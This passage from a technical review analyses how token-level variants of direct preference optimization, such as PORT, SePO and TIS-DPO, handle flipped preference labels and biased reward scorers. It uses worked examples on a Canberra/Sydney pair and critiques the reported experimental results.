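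A smaller $\alpha$ means noisier labels. For a reward difference of 2, the flip probability is 12 percent if $\alpha = 1$ and 27 percent if $\alpha = 0.5$.

The Canberra pair has a margin of 1.8, so with $\beta = 1$ the DPO gate is 0.142 for the correct label and 0.858 for the flipped one. If 30 percent of annotators mislabelled this pair, the average push would be $0.7 \times 0.142 - 0.3 \times 0.858 = -0.158$, and training would shrink the margin. The two pushes balance at a margin of $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, where the policy still favours the right answer. With many labels per pair, noise at this constant rate would therefore weaken the preference without reversing it. But most datasets have one label per pair, and a model that trains for long enough can memorise the wrong labels.

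Both models assume that a label is more likely right than wrong. Neither covers a consistent bias, such as annotators who nearly always prefer the longer answer even when it is worse.

### The Canberra pair with its label flipped

The next table shows how strongly each rule weights "Canberra", relative to giving every token in the response the same weight. It uses the scores and settings from the earlier examples and assumes the scorers learned from mostly correct labels.

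| Method | Correct label ("Canberra" pushed up) | Flipped label ("Canberra" pushed down) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency mask | 1 | 1 |
| AttentionPO | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| ConfPO | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| SePO, keeping a quarter | 4 | 0 |
| TIS-DPO | 2.23 | 0.45 |
| TGDPO | 1.16 | 0.84 |

The frequency mask, AttentionPO and ConfPO choose tokens without using the label, so a wrong label doesn't change their choice. When the label is wrong, AttentionPO and ConfPO concentrate the damage on the token that matters. ConfPO also keeps penalised tokens in its mask because they become even less likely, while reinforced tokens may become likely enough to drop out. With a flipped label, it would therefore keep penalising "Canberra" until the gate closed.

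The frequency mask has a small advantage here because it shrinks the margin. DPO pushes the flipped pair six times as hard as the correct one, while the mask pushes it about four times as hard (0.802 against 0.198). A lower $\beta$ would have a similar effect.

SePO, TIS-DPO and TGDPO use signed scores, which can contradict the label. With the flipped label, SePO selects by highest score in the Sydney answer, which gives "is" or the full stop. It selects by lowest score in the Canberra answer, which gives the "Sydney" after "not" and one of the opening words. Neither decisive token is selected, so the flipped pair does little direct harm to the policy's knowledge of the capital. With TIS-DPO, if the policy has the same log-ratios as the scorer, the gate is 0.69 and the push on "Canberra" is 0.31, compared with 0.86 in DPO.

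This protection depends on the scorer being right where the label is wrong, so it would fail if most annotators believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia.

Learned masks and gradient weights can also reduce the effect of a flipped label. In the simplest version of SparsePO, training lowers the weight of any token whose log-ratio contradicts the label, which would include "Canberra" and the wrong "Sydney". GAW-PO could also lower the weight of "Canberra" if that token's gradient agrees with the preferred responses in the rest of the dataset, but its formula never reduces a weight below 0.27.

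### The bias that PORT tries to reduce

PORT was designed for noisy labels. It compares the gradient from noisy data with the gradient that correct labels would give. Let $\delta_t = a_t^w - a_t^l$ be the difference between the log-ratios of the two responses at position $t$, so that DPO's margin is $\beta \sum_t \delta_t$. A correct label contributes the gradient $-\beta\,\sigma(-m) \sum_t \nabla \delta_t$ and a flipped one contributes $+\beta\,\sigma(m) \sum_t \nabla \delta_t$. Since $\sigma(m) + \sigma(-m) = 1$, the gate disappears when we subtract one from the other, and the average error in the gradient is

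$$B = \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[ \eta \sum_t \nabla \delta_t \right]$$

A pair distorts training more if its label is more likely to be wrong or if its gradients are larger.

Putting a weight $w_t$ on each position reduces this error but creates another, because the weights also change what the model learns from correct labels. Zhu, Wei and colleagues bound the first error by a constant times $\mathbb{E}[\eta\, w_t \|\nabla \delta_t\|]$. They bound the second by a constant times the square root of the KL divergence between the weighted and unweighted data. They then minimise a simpler combination of the two,

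$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \eta\, w_t \|\nabla \delta_t\| \right] + \frac{1}{\lambda} \mathbb{E}\left[ w_t \log w_t \right]$$

with the average weight fixed at 1. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance. Setting the derivative to zero gives the ideal weight:

$$w_t^* \propto \exp\left( -\lambda\, \eta \|\nabla \delta_t\| \right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a position with a 10 percent flip probability and a gradient of length 1 gets a relative weight of 0.90. A position with a 40 percent flip probability and a gradient of length 2 gets 0.45.

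The flip probability $\eta$ is the same for every token in a pair, including "Canberra" and the comma. Within a pair, only the size of the gradient distinguishes one position from another. The theory therefore provides no way to find an error such as a wrong date, although PORT's introduction uses errors of this kind to motivate token weights. It also implies the opposite selection rule to ConfPO, which keeps unlikely tokens because they tend to have large gradients. Both could be right if tokens with large gradients provide most of the useful signal and also cause most of the damage when a label is wrong.

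For constant noise, Zhu, Wei and colleagues derive that the ideal weight helps only if the flip rate exceeds the average gate. The gate starts at 0.5, so early in training this condition fails for any flip rate below 50 percent, and the weights would remove more good signal than noise. The condition can hold later, once the policy separates most of the correctly labelled pairs. For noise that depends on the reward difference, the condition is $\alpha < 1$, assuming the policy's margin matches the true reward difference.

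### Probability ranks as a substitute

A developer knows neither the flip probabilities nor, without much extra computation, the gradient of every token. PORT therefore replaces both with a comparison of token probabilities:

1. Collect the policy's probabilities for all the tokens in a batch of 16 pairs.
2. Give each token a rank $F$ between 0 and 1, the share of tokens in the batch that have a lower probability.
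3. At each position, subtract the preferred token's rank from the rejected token's rank to get the gap $\Delta_t = F_t^l - F_t^w$.
4. Weight the position by $w_t = \gamma\, e^{-\rho \Delta_t}$, with $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.3$.

A large positive gap means that the policy assigns a much higher probability to the rejected token than to the preferred one. PORT treats such a gap as a sign that the label is wrong.

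The paper's overview diagram shows the exponent with the opposite sign, $+\rho\Delta_t$. Only the minus sign fits the theory and the surrounding explanation, since a plus sign would emphasise the positions that PORT treats as unreliable. The sign in the released code is worth checking before using the method.

The gap is a weak substitute for its target. Across 8,752 tokens, its correlation with the gradient size multiplied by the flip probability was 0.45. Zhu, Wei and colleagues call this strong, but it explains only about a fifth of the variation. Swapping the two responses also reverses the sign of the gap but leaves the gradient size and the ideal weight unchanged. The gap can therefore react to a flipped label, which the ideal weight cannot, but the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover the gap.

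With these settings, the weights can range from 1.11 to 2.02, so PORT gives every position more weight than DPO does but never gives one position twice the weight of another. Most of the difference from DPO may come from $\gamma$, which acts like raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.15. In a search over settings, increasing $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 1.5 raised the average margin on held-out pairs from 0.09 to 0.31. With $\gamma$ at 1.5, changing $\rho$ only moved the margin between 0.26 and 0.31. The experiments lack a control with $\rho = 0$, which would keep the larger scale but remove the token weights.

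### Pairing by position and confident mistakes

PORT compares the two responses position by position, regardless of which tokens are there. In the Canberra pair, this works well for the first four positions. The opening gets equal weights in both responses and still cancels, and "Canberra" is compared with "Sydney". At position 5, however, PORT compares a comma with a full stop, and it compares the last three tokens of the longer answer only with padding.

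Suppose "Canberra" and the full stop each have a rank of 0.4, and "Sydney" and the comma each have a rank of 0.2. With the correct label, PORT gives a weight of 1.59 to position 4, which compares "Canberra" with "Sydney", and 1.41 to position 5, which compares the full stop with the comma. Flipping the label swaps these weights, so PORT correctly gives less weight to the city comparison but gives more to the punctuation comparison. In two long answers with different wording, almost every comparison after the opening would be as arbitrary as the punctuation one. OTPO avoids this problem by matching tokens through the model's internal states.

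PORT also cannot distinguish a wrong policy from a wrong label. If the policy is confident that Sydney is Australia's capital, "Sydney" might have a rank of 0.8 and "Canberra" one of 0.05. PORT then lowers the weight at that position from 1.5 to 1.2, although the label is correct and this is the fact the policy most needs to learn. The narrow range of the weights limits both this harm and the benefit when the label is wrong.

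The results of an experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B on 128 pairs are ambiguous in the same way. Zhu, Wei and colleagues split the pairs by how far the untrained policy ranked the preferred response above the rejected one. A reward model's rankings matched the labels for 83 percent of the well-separated pairs and 59 percent of the others. With DPO, the policy learned both groups at about the same speed, while with PORT it learned the well-separated pairs much faster. The researchers interpret this as PORT concentrating on reliable labels, but the policy may equally have learned less from difficult pairs. A developer most needs to know whether the label or the policy is wrong when the policy ranks the rejected response higher, but the sample seems to contain no such pairs, since the lowest reported separation is zero.

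### Results with flipped labels

In the main experiment, Zhu, Wei and colleagues flipped 30 percent of the labels in AlpacaFarm, a dataset of simulated human feedback. The table shows how often GPT-4 rated each trained model's answers above those of the model before preference training, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Method | What it changes | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
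| DPO | Nothing | 56.8 ± 0.9% | 46.3 ± 1.2% |
| cDPO | Softens every label | 60.5 ± 0.3% | 46.9 ± 0.8% |
| Dr.DPO | Weights whole pairs | 61.6 ± 1.0% | 52.5 ± 0.8% |
| β-DPO | Adjusts $\beta$ during training | 63.2 ± 1.0% | 50.2 ± 0.9% |
| SamS | Schedules which pairs to train on | 64.8 ± 0.9% | 53.8 ± 1.1% |
| PORT | Weights token positions | 67.6 ± 1.8% | 53.6 ± 1.4% |

PORT clearly beats DPO on both models. It leads SamS by 2.8 points on LLaMA2-7B and is level with it on Qwen3-4B. Choosing only among whole pairs, as SamS does, can therefore achieve most of PORT's gain over DPO, which is plausible when the noise also affects whole pairs.

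PORT is the only method in the comparison that selects or weights individual tokens. TIS-DPO would have been an informative competitor because it had already done well with 20 percent of its labels flipped. Its scorers are copies of the policy, and one version changes only the prompt, although Zhu, Wei and colleagues object that it needs an external reward model.

They also trained models on HH-RLHF with different amounts of noise and had a classifier judge one answer to each of 100 risky prompts.

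| Safe answers out of 100 | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45 | 42 | 38 |
| SamS | 53 | 53 | 46 |
| β-DPO | 54 | 51 | 47 |
| PORT | 56 | 55 | 53 |

Each number has a sampling error of about five, so PORT's lead over SamS and β-DPO at 20 percent noise is too small on its own to show that PORT is better. PORT loses only three safe answers as the noise doubles, while DPO loses seven, but most of PORT's lead over DPO is already present at 20 percent. The paper reports no results with clean labels, so we can't tell how much of that lead comes from robustness to noise.

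When the noise depended on the reward difference, at a stated level of 40 percent, PORT gave 49 safe answers and DPO gave 38. PORT's lead may be smaller in this setting because flipped labels could be harder to detect in close pairs, where the policy does not favor either response clearly enough for the label to conflict with it.

GPT-4 also compared these answers with the original model's, but its win rates add little evidence. With constant noise, any two methods with the same number of safe answers have win rates within 0.1 points of each other. Two separate graders of 100 answers would normally disagree more than that, and the paper doesn't explain the match. The safety score also doesn't require a useful answer. In the printed example, a user asks how to push their sister into a river. The PORT model replies with a long, unrelated story about Mother's Day, which the classifier counts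 as harmless.

PORT needs several pairs in a batch to compute useful ranks. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, its win rate against the original model was 39.1 percent with one pair per batch, 42.8 percent with four and 44.3 percent with 16. GPT-4, the judge, preferred the original model at all three batch sizes.

### Label noise in other token-level methods

TI-DPO's gradient-based weights do not depend on the preference label. In *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compute them from the model's highest next-token score at the end of the response. A token can therefore get a high weight because it affects how the response ends, even if it doesn't affect which response is better.

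With 40 percent of the labels flipped, DPO's accuracy fell from 69.3 to 60.1 percent, while TI-DPO's fell from 73.0 to 68.3. TI-DPO's smaller drop cannot come from detecting the flipped pairs, because its weights would be the same for either label and its additional loss pulls the policy's own output towards whichever response the dataset marks as preferred. The drop may be smaller because the weights limit how closely the policy can fit any single pair, much as the uniform weights that Dutulescu and colleagues tested made training more stable.

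*TLRS-DPO* (2026) restricts updates to tokens that it scores as high-risk. With 20 percent of the labels flipped, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell less than that of any other method in the comparison. The paper credits the restriction with preventing the model from overfitting to wrong labels. *TokenRatio* tested Llama 3 8B with 10 percent of the labels flipped. The method's scores fell but stayed close to those from clean data. This result is only weak evidence of how the method would handle heavier noise.

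### Reward models' preference for common words

Faulty scorers have been studied less than flipped labels, but *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) measured an error directly relevant to token selection in ten reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and to the same question with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". The researchers checked whether more common English words got higher scores.

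| Question | Models that favour common words | After controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The control matters because positive words are more common in English and fit the first two questions better. It removes most of the effect for "best", but not for "worst". The evidence therefore supports a bias towards common words in many reward models, though not in every model or for every question. Christian and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the base models, which learned to predict common words during pretraining. One of the ten reward models was ArmoRM, which ranked the training pairs in several token-selection experiments.

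They did not study token selection, so any effect on it is an inference. Suppose a scorer adds 0.15 to its scores for "The", "is", the comma and the full stop in the Canberra pair. SePO at 40 percent would then keep "is" or the full stop in the preferred response instead of "not". In TIS-DPO, the weight of "is" would rise from 1.22 to 1.42 in the preferred response and fall from 0.82 to 0.70 in the rejected one. The net push on this shared word would grow from 0.40 to 0.71, an increase unrelated to the preference. A frequency mask would remove these tokens regardless of their scores.

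The bias may be weaker in scorers that use log-ratios. SePO subtracts the log-probabilities of the oracle's starting model, so a preference for common words that both models share cancels out. In Selective-DPO, the two models may come from different pretraining runs, so such preferences may not cancel. But if a biased reward model labelled the pairs, the oracle can learn the bias during DPO, and the subtraction won't remove it. The one-word answers also don't show how a reward model treats a comma or "the" inside a sentence.

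Other inherited preferences could affect selection in the same way. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), reward models based on Llama lean towards words about agency and those based on Gemma towards words about communion, or connection with others. The underlying language models already differed in the same way. Two developers with the same preference data might therefore reinforce different words because they started from different models.

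### Mismatched and degraded scorers

A scorer may also work well on its training data and fail on new text. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared ordinary reward models, which compute a score from a network's internal state, with DPO-style ones, which compute it from token probabilities. When both kinds were trained with the same data, loss and starting model, the DPO-style models relied more on superficial features of the tokens and often generalised worse, especially when the wording changed.

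This is a problem for SePO, TGDPO and the DPO-trained version of TIS-DPO, which use DPO-style scorers because they need a score for every token. A scorer that has learned to reward "The capital is Canberra" might give less useful scores to "It's Canberra, actually". If so, developers should be cautious about using a scorer trained on one dataset to select tokens in another.

A bad scorer seems to do more harm when it has more influence on the weights. TGDPO, whose weights were nearly uniform, performed almost as well with worse scores. AttentionPO, whose weights were very uneven, lost its lead over DPO when the weights came from a weaker model. SePO, which discards most tokens, even made some policies worse when Yang and colleagues gave its oracle too little data. The frequency mask has no scorer to fail, but Saini and colleagues found it very sensitive to its threshold.

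These comparisons differ in models, data and kinds of damage, so they only suggest a pattern. A direct test would shuffle one good scorer's scores for 10, 20 or 40 percent of the tokens, then train some policies with hard masks and others with soft weights, both built from the same damaged scores.
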